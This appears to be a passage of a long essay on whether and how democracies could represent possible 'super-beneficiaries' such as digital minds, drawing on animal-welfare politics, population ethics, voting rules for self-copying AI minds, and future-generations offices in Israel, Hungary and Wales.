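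The organisers won in the General Court of the European Union on 25 November 2026. The court's summary of the judgment, *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), explains that the Commission must publish a new timeline whenever the old one runs out, so that citizens and the Parliament can follow what it is doing. But this duty lasts only as long as the Commission intends to act, and the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy points out that the Commission remains free to drop the ban. The institute also worries that the judgment will discourage the Commission from giving dates in future, since a promise without a date would have been safer for the Commission.

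By then the Commission had started to act again, one species at a time. In its livestock strategy of July 2026, it promised proposals for laying hens and meat chickens by the end of the year and for pigs by July 2027. It gave no date for rabbits, calves, ducks, geese or quail, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). These animals were on the original list, but they are less numerous or people think about them less.

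The proposal for hens was due on 9 December. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft that would give existing cage farms 12 years to convert. If the law took effect in 2028, they would have until 2040, 22 years after the petition began. About 135 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU's flock, lived in cages in 2025. Farms usually replace a hen after about a year and a half, so if every cage stayed in use until the deadline, roughly a billion more hens would live in them.

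In the draft, the Commission also estimated that the change would raise production costs by about 0.3 cents per egg, including the cost of no longer killing male chicks at birth. Someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay about 60 cents more. A farm with 100,000 hens that each lay 300 eggs a year would have €90,000 of extra costs, and probably more if it still uses cages, since the estimate is an average. Farmers therefore have a much stronger reason than consumers to lobby over the cost.

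### A party for the animals

Campaigners in the Netherlands founded the Party for the Animals in 2002, mainly to speak for animals in parliament. In 2006 it won two of the 150 seats in the lower house, becoming the first party of its kind to enter a national parliament. It won two seats again in 2010 and 2012, five in 2017, six in 2021, and three in both 2023 and 2025. It has never been part of a government.

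The party's greatest success in the lower house was a bill to ban slaughter without stunning, which some Jewish and Muslim communities practise for religious reasons. The bill passed in 2011 by 116 votes to 30, although the party held only two of the seats. A year later the upper house rejected it by 51 votes to 21, mainly out of concern for religious freedom. The government instead agreed with religious groups and slaughterhouses that workers must stun any animal still conscious 40 seconds after the cut.

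In 2021 the party got parliament to accept an amendment that would have stopped farmers from hurting animals to make them fit their housing, for example by docking pigs' tails. The government thought the amendment was unworkable and delayed it. In 2024 parliament replaced it with a law meant to achieve "animal-worthy" farming by 2040.

Both episodes suggest that a tiny party can get a question onto the agenda and find allies for it, but can't hold the coalition together once another strong interest objects. The party's founders expected this, and compared the party to a pacemaker in a marathon, whose job is to make the bigger runners go faster. It is hard to tell how much it has influenced the bigger parties. Dutch slaughterhouses still kill several hundred million animals a year, and the ban on mink farming, one of the country's biggest changes for animals, came from a bill that the Socialist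 Party introduced shortly before the Party for the Animals won its first seats.

Farmers also have a party, the Farmer–Citizen Movement, which was founded in 2019 and grew out of anger at environmental limits on livestock. It won seven seats in 2023, more than the Party for the Animals has ever had, and joined the government the next year with one of its members as agriculture minister. The Party for the Animals has not held that ministry, the one that matters most to farmed animals, in almost twenty years of trying. The Farmer–Citizen Movement fell to four seats in 2025.

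### Why people vote for what they don't buy

Forethought's argument for taxes predicts that people will vote for things they wouldn't pay for alone, and California's Proposition 12 fits this well. In 2018, fewer than one in five American hens lived outside cages, because most shoppers bought the cheaper eggs from caged hens. Yet 63% of California voters chose to ban the sale of those eggs. A ban costs a voter as much extra as buying cage-free eggs would, but it helps millions of hens instead of one or two.

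The prediction fits the Swiss initiative less well, because the initiative would also have bound everyone and still lost heavily. Laws seem to solve the free-rider problem only when voters already think the benefit is worth the price. Most voters apparently thought that better lives for animals were worth paying slightly more for eggs, but not worth transforming the food supply.

The gap between polls and results therefore has at least two causes. Some people who tell a pollster that they want better protection change their minds when they learn who would pay for it, which better explains the votes in Denver and Sonoma County. Others still want better protection but care so little that politicians lose nothing by disappointing them. This second cause is the better explanation for the delays in Brussels.

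### Whether super-beneficiaries would do better

Protecting farmed animals conflicts with what people want now, since almost everyone eats them and millions of people make a living from them. A law that reserved a galaxy a billion light years away for super-beneficiaries would take nothing from today's voters, and no industry depends on such a galaxy, so none would fight the law. If losses to voters and opposition from organised producers explain most of what has happened to farmed animals, super-beneficiaries should be much easier to favour.

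That advantage might not last until anyone could use the galaxies. If space settlement became practical, companies and movements that wanted the same resources would have a reason to organise, much as pork producers did once Proposition 12 threatened their sales. They could repeatedly ask a legislature to cancel the reservation. By the time Congress took up Proposition 12, its supporters included farms that had already converted. An empty reserve would have no such allies, but super-beneficiaries already living in one could defend it.

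Super-beneficiaries would also be much easier to ignore than farmed animals. Animal campaigners can make a simple request, because everyone understands that a sow that can't turn around is suffering and that a bigger pen would help. Advocates of super-beneficiaries would be asking people to create great happiness rather than relieve suffering, and the surveys suggest that people are cautious about that. Even campaigns for animals have succeeded most at ending obvious cruelties and least at changing how land and money are used.

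Farmed animals also start with more public support than super-beneficiaries. Eight in ten Europeans already want more protection for farmed animals, so the animals' history mostly tests whether politicians deliver what a majority says it wants. No comparable majority has asked for anything on behalf of super-beneficiaries. Their advocates would first have to persuade people to care, and only then could they learn how many of those people would vote accordingly.

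A promise could even be less reliable if it requires little at first. The Commission could please 1.4 million people in 2021 while giving up almost nothing, because the expensive part would come later, and it missed its own deadline two and a half years afterward. A government that promised galaxies would be giving away something it didn't yet control, and its successors would have to keep the promise long after everyone who had voted for it had died.

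## Whether beings who may never exist can be represented

Campaigners for farmed animals act for creatures who already exist and whose needs are fairly easy to see. A representative of super-beneficiaries might act for beings who will exist only if the representative succeeds. Democratic theorists have mostly discussed the milder problem of how to represent future humans.

Arguments for representing future people usually start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Dahl gave one of the first formulations in 1970. Supporters use the principle to solve the "boundary problem" of who should get to vote, which can't be settled by a vote because someone must first decide who takes part. If today's laws affect people who are born later, the principle seems to give those people a say too. Its implications are less clear when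 the decision is whether somebody will be born at all.

### Voting by guardian angel

Gustaf Arrhenius worked through that case in a paper for *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (Roussos and Bowman, 2021). He describes an ideal democracy and sets aside practical difficulties. Everyone who can't vote, including every possible future person, has a guardian angel, an imaginary proxy who votes for whatever is best for that person. Each vote is weighted by how much the person stands to gain or lose.

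The vote of a possible person's angel depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. If it can, and if never existing counts as zero welfare, the angel of a person with welfare *a* in outcome A and *b* in outcome B casts |*a* − *b*| votes for whichever outcome is better for that person. The votes for A minus the votes for B then equal the sum of everyone's *a* − *b*, which is the total welfare in A minus the total welfare in B. The outcome with more total welfare therefore always wins, as total utilitarianism requires.

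Guardian angels would give super-beneficiaries far more than a share of the resources. In Hong's example, the resources for one human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much welfare, so their angels would outvote the human by 1,000 to 1. The angels would also choose policy B, which leaves humans nothing, over policy C, because B contains slightly more welfare. Arrhenius points out that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would likewise outvote a smaller one with excellent lives, which Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". This could be a reason to reject guardian angels or a new reason to accept the repugnant conclusion.

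The algebra is sound, so any mistake must be in the assumptions. One doubtful assumption is that votes should be weighted, since real democracies don't give extra votes to people who feel everything intensely. The weights also require a common scale of welfare for very different minds. And welfare may be the wrong measure of what is at stake. Arrhenius gives the example of someone whose welfare suffers because a neighbour's reading disgusts them, but who still shouldn't have any power over what the neighbour reads. By the same reasoning, disgust at strange minds in a distant galaxy might not entitle anyone to vote against them.

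The most important assumption here is that a possible person has something at stake. If existing can't be better or worse than never existing, the angels of possible people have no reason to prefer either outcome, and the people who will exist anyway decide everything. Arrhenius expects that present people would then usually get their way. Super-beneficiaries whose existence depends on the decision would have no effective votes. But the angels of possible minds also couldn't object to those minds being created in constant torment, which most people would find hard to accept. So the all-affected principle can give super-beneficiaries everything or nothing, depending on whether existing can be better or worse than never existing, which democratic theory can't settle.

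### The non-identity problem

Future humans raise a related difficulty. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so even a small change in when people have children, or with whom, changes who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's example of a community that uses up its natural resources, so that people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterward. If the community had conserved its resources, different people would have been born. As long as the later people have lives worth living, they can't say conservation would have been better for them. The non-identity problem is that the community's choice seems wrong even though it is worse for nobody.

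In *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that major political decisions don't "affect", in the ordinary sense of the word, anyone born more than a few generations from now, and that the all-affected principle therefore doesn't require us to represent them. He still thinks it is wrong to dispose of nuclear waste carelessly, but says the reason can't be that it harms particular future people.

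The political scientist Michael Rose thinks the non-identity problem hardly matters in practice. In *Non-identity – So what?* (2019), he points out that nobody can represent the personal interests of unborn individuals in politics anyway, only general interests that future people will plausibly have. Somebody will probably be alive in 2150 and want clean air, so a proxy can argue for clean air without knowing who that person will be.

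This works less well for super-beneficiaries. A proxy could use it to demand good conditions for digital minds that companies will create anyway, whichever minds those turn out to be. But if the decision is whether to create any super-beneficiaries, there may never be anyone with the general interests the proxy is defending.

### Whether possible beings have claims

Giacomo Floris tries to distinguish future people who have claims on us from possible people who don't. In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* (2026), he argues that distant future people already have rights because they are "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. On his view, a government that spends its climate budget on trivial benefits for living people wrongs future people now, even if a later generation repairs the damage before it hurts anyone. His argument doesn't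 apply to "merely possible persons", who could exist but never will.

Floris thinks the present rights of expected persons are weaker than those of living people. Being likely to become a person matters only because being a person matters, much as an opportunity to educate poor children is valuable only because educating them is. When the interests are equally weighty, living people come first, but protecting future people from disaster can take priority over giving living people something trivial.

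For super-beneficiaries, this test is circular, because how likely they are to exist depends on what we decide. If a treaty made it 90% likely that someone would create them, they could count as expected persons, and breaking the treaty might wrong them, but if everyone refused to create them, they would be merely possible and the refusal would wrong nobody. Floris's account could therefore help protect a reserve that people already expected to last, but it gives no reason to set one up.

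Another objection applies to any theory on which only actual people count. Caspar Hare argues in *Voices from another world* (2007) that such theories can make the rightness of an act depend on whether someone performs it. Suppose an engineer could create a mind that would live in torment. If the engineer creates the mind, it is actual and its suffering makes the act wrong, but if the engineer refrains, it never exists and its suffering was never a reason to refrain. A useful theory should let the engineer work out what to do before acting.

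However, possible beings could have full moral status and still have no claim to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a happy child who is never born does lose something, but the loss doesn't matter morally because the child never exists. A miserable child's loss does matter, because that child exists and suffers it. On this view, a guardian angel could object to creating a being with a bad life, but couldn't demand the creation of one with a good life. *Possible People* holds instead that existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. An angel could then say that a being would benefit from being created, but not that it would be worse off otherwise.

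### Representing a value instead of a client

A proxy could avoid these puzzles by not claiming to represent anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that we should create additional good for the universe in general rather than for any possible person. The proxy would then argue that a universe with super-beneficiaries is better, much as a conservation agency can protect a landscape without believing it has interests.

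Tännsjö favours something similar for decisions about the distant future. Democracy can be a way of adding up voters' interests or of finding the right answer. The second idea relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 1,001 voters each have a 51% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 74% of the time. That falls to about 26% if each voter's chance is 49%. The theorem is therefore encouraging only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong about unfamiliar minds, and nobody knows whether they are.

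An office that represents a value also needs a different justification from one that represents existing clients. Existing clients can claim a voice simply because a decision affects them, but someone who speaks for total welfare has to explain why that value should have an office when wilderness, or the glory of God, does not. The case for super-beneficiaries is strongest on a linear view of value. Most voters don't share that view, and they might see the office as a publicly funded campaign for it.

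### What a proxy normally needs

If the proxy does claim to have a client, the usual requirements of representation apply. An essay on Philosophy News explains that representatives normally need authorisation from the people they represent and must be accountable to them. They also need to know what their clients want or what would be good for them.

Super-beneficiaries can't authorise a representative, but neither can babies or hens, for whom a court or parliament can appoint a guardian. Accountability is harder to replace. A child may grow up and complain about a bad guardian, but if a proxy for super-beneficiaries fails completely, they will never exist to complain. Nor would approval from those who do come to exist show that a decision was good. Tännsjö considers a choice between ten billion very happy future people and eleven billion different people whose lives would be barely worth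 living. Whichever group comes to exist will be glad of the decision. Living people would therefore have to judge the proxy's work, as they do for existing offices for future generations, some of which politicians later closed or weakened.

The third requirement, knowledge, fails because the super-beneficiaries' wants aren't yet fixed. A proxy for hens can study hens, but whoever designs the super-beneficiaries could choose what they want. A proxy who only had to satisfy its clients could therefore propose minds whose only wish was already satisfied, such as the wish that fourteen stars exist. To avoid this, the proxy would need a standard of welfare that doesn't depend on what its clients happen to want, so even a proxy with clients would partly be representing a value.

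### An office for the wrong beings

A law creating such an office would also have to specify whom the office represents. Dickens says only that the best universe would contain "some other type of being". In their introduction to an interview with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, recorded in December 2025, Zershaaneh Qureshi and Robert Wiblin warn that we could be badly mistaken about what it takes for an AI to matter morally. Even people who agree about that could disagree about which experiences are best, because ethics leaves so many questions open.

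Asking digital minds whether they have experiences may not settle whether they do. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey estimated what proportion of digital minds would systematically deny having experiences that they did have. The median answer was 11.5% and the mean was 23%.

Choosing the wrong kind of being could waste nearly everything the office had won. Suppose it secures 1% of the accessible universe, or 200 million galaxies. There are ten equally plausible kinds of being, but only one is a super-beneficiary, and the others produce a thousandth as much welfare per galaxy. If the office picks one kind at random, there is a 90% chance that its galaxies will do only as much good as 200,000 galaxies given to super-beneficiaries. If it divides them equally among all ten kinds, it gets the equivalent of about 20 million. If it waits until someone identifies the super-beneficiary, it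 can get the full 200 million.

On a linear view of value, waiting is therefore best if the reserve has more than about a 10% chance of surviving until someone identifies the right beings and is believed. The law could leave the beings unspecified and describe only how to choose them later. But a vague purpose would make it easier for a later government to claim that its own favourite project qualified.

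### Seats and extra votes

Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed in 1983 that legislatures reserve some seats for representatives of future people, and Andrew Dobson later took up the idea. They compared these representatives to trustees who manage an estate for unborn descendants. Tännsjö finds the comparison unconvincing in a democracy, because future people can't hold the representatives responsible.

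In *Votes for the future* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Wells proposed extra votes instead. He pointed out that foreigners who suffer from a country's decisions can at least petition their own governments or write in that country's newspapers, while future citizens can do neither. Under his proposal, according to ConservativeHome's *Heresy of the week: dead people should have the vote* (2014), charitable foundations, environmental groups and non-partisan think tanks would share a block of votes equal to about 10% of the electorate. ConservativeHome objected that someone would have to choose the organisations.

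The trustees' block of votes would help only causes that were already popular. If 100 people and ten trustees all vote, a proposal needs 56 of the 110 votes, so it can pass with the support of 46 people and every trustee. If trustees for animals had held such a block in the votes on farming in Switzerland, Denver and Sonoma County, all three measures would still have failed, because none won more than 37% of the vote.

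Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggested that the whole electorate could act as trustee for future people. Arrhenius notes that they don't explain why the electorate would be a suitable trustee. Their proposal would also leave the decision with the voters who already make it.

Giving animals seats would be a useful trial. Tännsjö says in a footnote that a scheme meant to match his own hedonistic utilitarianism would have to represent sentient animals too. Animals can't dismiss a representative, and the Dutch Party for the Animals answers to human voters. But outsiders could at least check whether fewer hens lived in cages after the representative took office. Nobody could check a representative of super-beneficiaries in a similar way until some existed.

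A representative doesn't need a vote. Arrhenius mentions that some affected parties might instead have a veto, a right to join the debate or a right to make proposals. The right to make proposals seems the safest for beings nobody can consult, because it would let an unaccountable representative raise the subject without controlling the result.

### Beings of higher moral status

Once super-beneficiaries exist, they may be able to speak for themselves, and people will have to decide how much say they deserve. Philosophers have recently become more interested in whether some beings could matter more than humans. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) consider whether the interests of near-future AI systems, individually or together, could outweigh those of humans.

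*Superhuman Moral Standing*, by Eric Schwitzgebel, describes three ways a being could have higher moral standing than humans. One is to have far more of something that already gives humans their standing, such as pleasure, rationality or the ability to flourish. One objection is that we don't think passionate people matter more than calm ones, which suggests that everyone above some threshold counts equally. Schwitzgebel replies that a large enough difference might become a difference in kind, or might give a being's interests more weight in practice even if its formal status were equal.

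A being could also have a valuable capacity that we can't imagine, just as sea turtles can't understand cryptocurrency. Anyone who thinks moral standing has several sources will find this hard to rule out, but no human proxy could recognise the capacity or argue from it. One reader of the essay replied that people would be right not to create such beings, and to destroy them if they became a threat, as we would with cows that became brilliant enough to plot against us.

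Finally, we might not be able to count the beings. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that splits into a hundred copies whenever it likes and later merges again. There may be no definite answer to whether it deserves the consideration due to one person, a hundred people or some number in between, but anyone running an election would still have to decide how many votes it gets.

### Votes for minds that copy themselves

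The case for giving some digital minds a vote is strong. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, with a mind much like an adult human's. Emma has to live under laws and economic rules but can't vote, own property or sign contracts. The company that runs Emma doesn't let it form political opinions, because they might annoy customers. Most people would call it unjust to treat a human this way.

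But suppose that 1,000 humans share an electorate with one such mind, and it copies itself 2,000 times. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind that makes exact duplicates of itself might have to share its voting power with them. The table compares this rule with quotas (limits on births) and bonds (deposits from parents), which they proposed for protecting the welfare system. The figures for the quotas and bonds are invented.

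| Rule | Human votes | Digital votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One being, one vote | 1,000 | 2,001 | The copies win with two thirds of the vote |
| Copies share their creator's vote | 1,000 | 1 | Humans keep control |
| Quota of 100 new copies a year | 1,000 | 101 after one year, 1,001 after ten | Humans lose control in the tenth year |
| Bond of $500 for each copy | 1,000 | 1,001 for $500,000 | The mind can buy a majority |

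A quota delays the problem, and a much stricter one could protect humans for longer. A bond protects the welfare budget much better than it protects the election. It only has to cover what a copy needs to live on, so it would be lowest for the minds that are cheapest to run, which could also multiply fastest.

Only shared votes remove the incentive to copy oneself for political gain. They also deal with the fission-fusion monster, which would have one vote however many pieces it was in on election day. But they seem to conflict with another of Shulman and Bostrom's principles, that two beings who differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. A copy would have 1/2,001 of a vote, while a human with the same abilities would have a whole vote. Shulman and Bostrom reply that people would probably accept a similar rule for humans if humans could duplicate themselves.

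That answer is convincing on the day of copying, when all 2,001 minds have the same opinions, but it becomes weaker as they lead separate lives. Human children get a full vote after about 18 years, but a digital mind that runs a thousand times faster would live through 18 subjective years in less than a week. A waiting period measured in subjective time would therefore hardly delay its vote, while one measured in calendar time could leave it without a full vote for thousands of subjective years.

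A creator could also evade the rule by building 2,000 slightly different minds that all shared its politics. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover any mind whose values someone else had chosen. It would then reduce the votes of minds that had done nothing to manipulate an election, including most super-beneficiaries.

Another flaw of one being, one vote is that it favours small minds. Arb Research criticises Shulman and Bostrom for conflating a single being whose interests outweigh those of humans with a crowd of copies whose interests do so together. The difference matters in an election, because a giant mind with as much welfare as a million people would have one vote, but if its hardware ran a million small minds instead, they would have a million.

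The forum discussion *Ideas wanted: democracy in an Em world* asked what would happen to democracy if people could upload and copy their minds. One reply argued that giving every copy a vote would force governments to restrict copying severely, even though copies could be very useful. If governments allowed copying but denied copies the vote, most of the population would have no say.

Humans may refuse long before that. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds existed, but only 30% would want them to have civil rights beyond basic protection from harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for some rights, especially rights against interference, but warns that other rights could give digital minds more legitimate power, making it easier for them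 to take over.

Shared votes would prevent super-beneficiaries from taking over by election, but would also let humans easily outvote them. A trillion super-beneficiaries descended from one original mind would have a single vote against the 1,000 humans, who could vote at any time to take back the super-beneficiaries' galaxies. A constitution that divided votes this way would also have to give super-beneficiaries some other protection, such as a veto over changes to their share.

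## Public offices for future generations in Israel, Hungary and Wales

Israel, Hungary and Wales have each set up a public office to represent people not yet born. Future humans are easier to represent than super-beneficiaries, yet Israel closed its office after one term and Hungary demoted its own within four years. The Welsh office has lasted a decade, but its powers are much weaker. One explanation is that an office able to obstruct politicians makes enemies who get rid of it, so the offices that survive are those that only give advice and achieve less.

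### Israel's power to delay bills

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created the Commission for Future Generations by law in March 2001. According to a paper published by the World Future Council (2016), a foundation that promotes such offices, the commission was meant to spot bills that could harm future generations and have the means to stop them. A special Knesset committee chose the commissioner, and the Speaker appointed him. Shlomo Shoham, a judge, was the only person to hold the post.

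Shoham could examine any bill, give his opinion in committee or attach it to the text, and propose his own bills. He also had extensive rights to information. According to FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), his most significant power was probably his power to delay bills, since he could insist on enough time to prepare an opinion.

A right to more time can give a commissioner leverage because governments are often short of time. If a coalition has 30 days left to pass a budget and the commissioner wants 20 of them to study one clause, ministers may prefer to drop the clause. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the World Future Council's view that the commission had an informal veto. The commission's influence is hard to measure because a clause that ministers drop to avoid a delay never reaches a vote.

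The commission closed in 2006. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, later told the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that the commissioner's considerable powers, including the power to delay bills, had ultimately led to the closure (*Fit for the Future?*, 2026). They gave this evidence almost twenty years afterwards, but their explanation is plausible because the politicians whose bills Shoham could delay also decided whether his office continued. After the closure, five members of the Knesset introduced a private bill to create a new commission (Lasky, Raz and colleagues, 2021).

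### Hungary's ombudsman becomes a deputy

Individual members of Hungary's parliament began proposing an ombudsman for future generations in 2001, without success. An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints against public bodies. The parties agreed on the idea after talks in 2006 and 2007, with strong support from the president. According to a presentation published by the OECD, the new office did not come from a deliberate government policy. In November 2007 parliament amended the existing law on ombudsmen almost unanimously, according to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2009*. Three votes to fill the post failed before parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, a lawyer, to a six-year term in May 2008.

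Fülöp led an independent office with the same standing as Hungary's other ombudsmen. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) described his powers as strong and very specific. But on 1 January 2012, the day Hungary's new constitution took effect, another law merged his office into the general human rights ombudsman's. Converge, a research project that evaluated the change, found that Fülöp had become a deputy with a staff of four. He resigned that year because of the changes, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights.

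According to FDSD, the ombudsman and the deputy can comment on draft laws and on plans that affect future generations' quality of life, and they receive petitions that may lead to a Constitutional Court review. Parliament still elects the deputy, and the weaker post seems less contentious. In 2017, members elected the environmental lawyer Gyula Bándi by 178 votes to 5, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*.

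### The Welsh commissioner

The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 applies to 55 Welsh public bodies, from the government to the National Library. Each must set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, such as a more equal Wales and a thriving Welsh language. Each must also meet present needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet theirs. Ministers appoint a commissioner for seven years, after consulting a Senedd committee, to guard future generations' interests and monitor the public bodies (Minnis 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker will hold it until 2030.

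The commissioner's strongest power is to review how a public body applies the Act. The body must take part, supply evidence and respond to any recommendations. Minnis writes that the body must also take all reasonable steps to follow them, but Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that it doesn't have to carry them out. Howe used this power twice in seven years, though she said threatening a review had sometimes been enough. The office's website now lists another review, *Section 20 Review – Project Ynni* (2026). Nobody has yet successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision in court.

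The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the office's budget was £1.6 million a year, compared with almost £30 billion for the public sector it is supposed to guide. Ministers set the budget, and a change in accounting rules means the commissioner can no longer keep the reserves that used to pay for reviews. So the government can limit how closely the commissioner scrutinises it without changing the law. The committee called the funding problem unacceptable. It recommended that the next government consider letting the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner, in time for the next postholder, and letting the commissioner take public bodies to court.

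### The M4 relief road

The office's best-known dispute was over the Welsh Government's plan to relieve congestion by building a new 23-kilometre stretch of the M4 motorway south of Newport. The road would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic landscape with protected wildlife. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales publicly opposed it as an old-fashioned solution. The Commissioner argued that the money, which the office then put at £1.1 billion, would do more good if spent on public transport, since a quarter of Welsh families had no car. An inspector heard evidence for 83 days and recommended building the road.

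Mark Drakeford, the first minister, refused in June 2019. In his decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport*, Drakeford (2019) gave two reasons and said each was enough on its own. The cabinet had decided in April that Wales couldn't afford the road, and he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage it would do to the Levels.

The second reason resembles Howe's argument, so she may have influenced the decision. But the lack of money would have stopped the road anyway, and Drakeford had become first minister only after the inspector reported. The refusal also didn't settle what the Act requires. Seventeen days later, Clark (2019) reported in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that Howe was going to meet the government to discuss fundamental differences over how to interpret the Act.

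The question came back in 2026, when several parties said during the Senedd election campaign that ministers should reconsider a relief road, according to the Caerphilly Observer. The new government, led by the nationalist Plaid Cymru, ruled out the cancelled route but on 6 October announced an 18-month study of other road improvements, according to Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road* (2026). That morning Walker had urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards", according to Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. Two weeks later Labour, which had cancelled the road while in power, tabled a motion calling the government's plans inadequate. Groves (2026), in *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road*, reported that the party now wanted a relief road.

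A decision to build a motorway binds a country for generations, but later governments can easily reverse a decision not to build one. Similarly, if a galaxy were left empty and reserved for super-beneficiaries, later decision-makers could still use it for something else.

### What reviewers have found in Wales

Wales has published more evaluations of its office than Israel or Hungary, and they mostly agree. In 2025 the Auditor General found that the Future Generations Act was changing conversations and some day-to-day decisions, but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee reached a similar view in March 2026, and the Senedd announced the findings under the headline *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026). The committee had taken evidence from dozens of organisations and consulted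 nearly 350 members of the public, most of whom knew little about the Act. Plaid Cymru has since promised to review the Act.

*Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new ministers by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, gives a more favourable account. It says that 50 public bodies responded to the commissioner's latest report, and that 22% of his recommendations have been adopted and another 30% accepted. All 13 boards that coordinate local services are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the report. But witnesses told the committee that it is hard to show that the Act caused any particular decision, since a council might have assessed its climate risks anyway.

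### The United Nations declaration

In September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The declaration commits them to consider people not yet born, but it isn't legally binding. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had proposed a special envoy to promote it. According to *Paragraph 32(a)*, a United Nations page that tracks progress on the declaration, member states agreed only to "take note" of the proposal.

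Guterres said in October 2024 that he would appoint an envoy, and a commentator for the United Nations University expected the appointment "quite soon". His staff had the job description and budget proposals ready by mid-2025. But he was also looking for savings across the organisation, and *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that he still hadn't appointed anyone by August 2026. His term ends on 31 December.

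Meanwhile, the secretary-general's office has been setting up a network of officials responsible for future generations across UN bodies, with a first meeting planned for early 2026. According to SOIF's *One year in practice*, member states will review progress in 2028, and the Netherlands uses a "Generation Test" to check whether policies are fair to different generations. Tilbury thinks this less visible work may prove just as important as the envoy. The envoy post was not filled, even though the envoy would have had no power to delay anything.

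### Does power shorten an office's life?

Israel is the clearest example of a powerful office that made enemies and closed. Hungary's case is less clear because the 2012 reform merged several ombudsmen's offices, so parliament might have demoted Fülöp even if he had upset no one. Converge also found that the office had limited influence on legislation, which suggests strong powers don't guarantee results. Wales fits the other half of the claim, since its office has survived but reviewers keep finding that too little has changed.

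However, Wales also has commissioners who are both powerful and secure. Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, described three types of commissioner to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee. Regulators, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, can set and enforce legal standards. Champions, such as the Children's Commissioner, defend a particular group's rights. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, who advises and encourages, and Walker called this the weakest type.

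| Office | Strongest power | Whom it could obstruct | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | Delaying bills | The parliament that decided its future | Closed after one term |
| Hungary's separate ombudsman | Investigations and legal proceedings | Public bodies | Became a deputy with four staff |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Reviews and recommendations | Nobody directly | Survives |
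| Welsh Language Commissioner | Enforcing legal standards | Organisations that must meet the standards | Survives |

Unlike Shoham, the Welsh Language Commissioner mostly regulates organisations that have no power to abolish it, and it serves many Welsh speakers who would notice if the government tried. Future generations can't complain, so an office that represents them needs either weaker powers or other people to defend it. Four offices are too few to prove this, but it explains what happened to them better than power alone does.

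An office's survival matters more the longer those it represents must wait for the decisions that affect them. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that politicians close a powerful office and a 2% chance that they close an advisory one. On average the first lasts 5 years and the second 50, so the powerful office has to do ten times as much good each year to achieve the same total. If governments don't divide up the galaxies for a century, the advisory office has a 13% chance of still existing when they do, and the powerful one has a chance of about one in five billion.

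### What an office for super-beneficiaries would need

The first change would be to widen the mandate. The Welsh commissioner is guardian of future generations "in Wales", and the Israeli bill of 2021 defined future generations as unborn people who will one day belong to the state's population. Neither would cover a mind in a distant galaxy, which would belong to no existing state's population. A law could cover any being capable of welfare, wherever it lived. But the Welsh duty is to protect future generations' ability to meet their own needs, and beings who never exist have no needs. The office would therefore also need a duty to consider whether creating super-beneficiaries would be good. It would then represent a value instead of a client, which is more contested.

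Adding this duty to an existing office could create a conflict of interest. Walker has called for a pause on new AI data centres, as reported in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres in Wales*. That policy might help future humans, but digital minds would need data centres to exist. A commissioner representing both groups would probably favour future humans, who are more like the voters, so super-beneficiaries would be safer with a separate office.

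The second change concerns time. The Welsh goals describe the country in 2050, and the commissioner will have to publish each major report sooner because the Senedd has just shortened its terms from five years to four. An office for super-beneficiaries would have to be ready whenever someone proposed to divide up space, but it wouldn't need to plan millions of years ahead. A law could therefore limit the office to giving advice until a government proposed to allocate resources outside the solar system, and then let it see the plans and delay them for a year.

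A year's delay would put almost none of the universe's resources out of reach. The office would also make few enemies in the meantime, because it would have nothing to obstruct. But rival states not bound by the law could send ships during that year. And once large claims were at stake, a legislature could repeal the office's power just before anyone used it, unless a constitution made repeal difficult.

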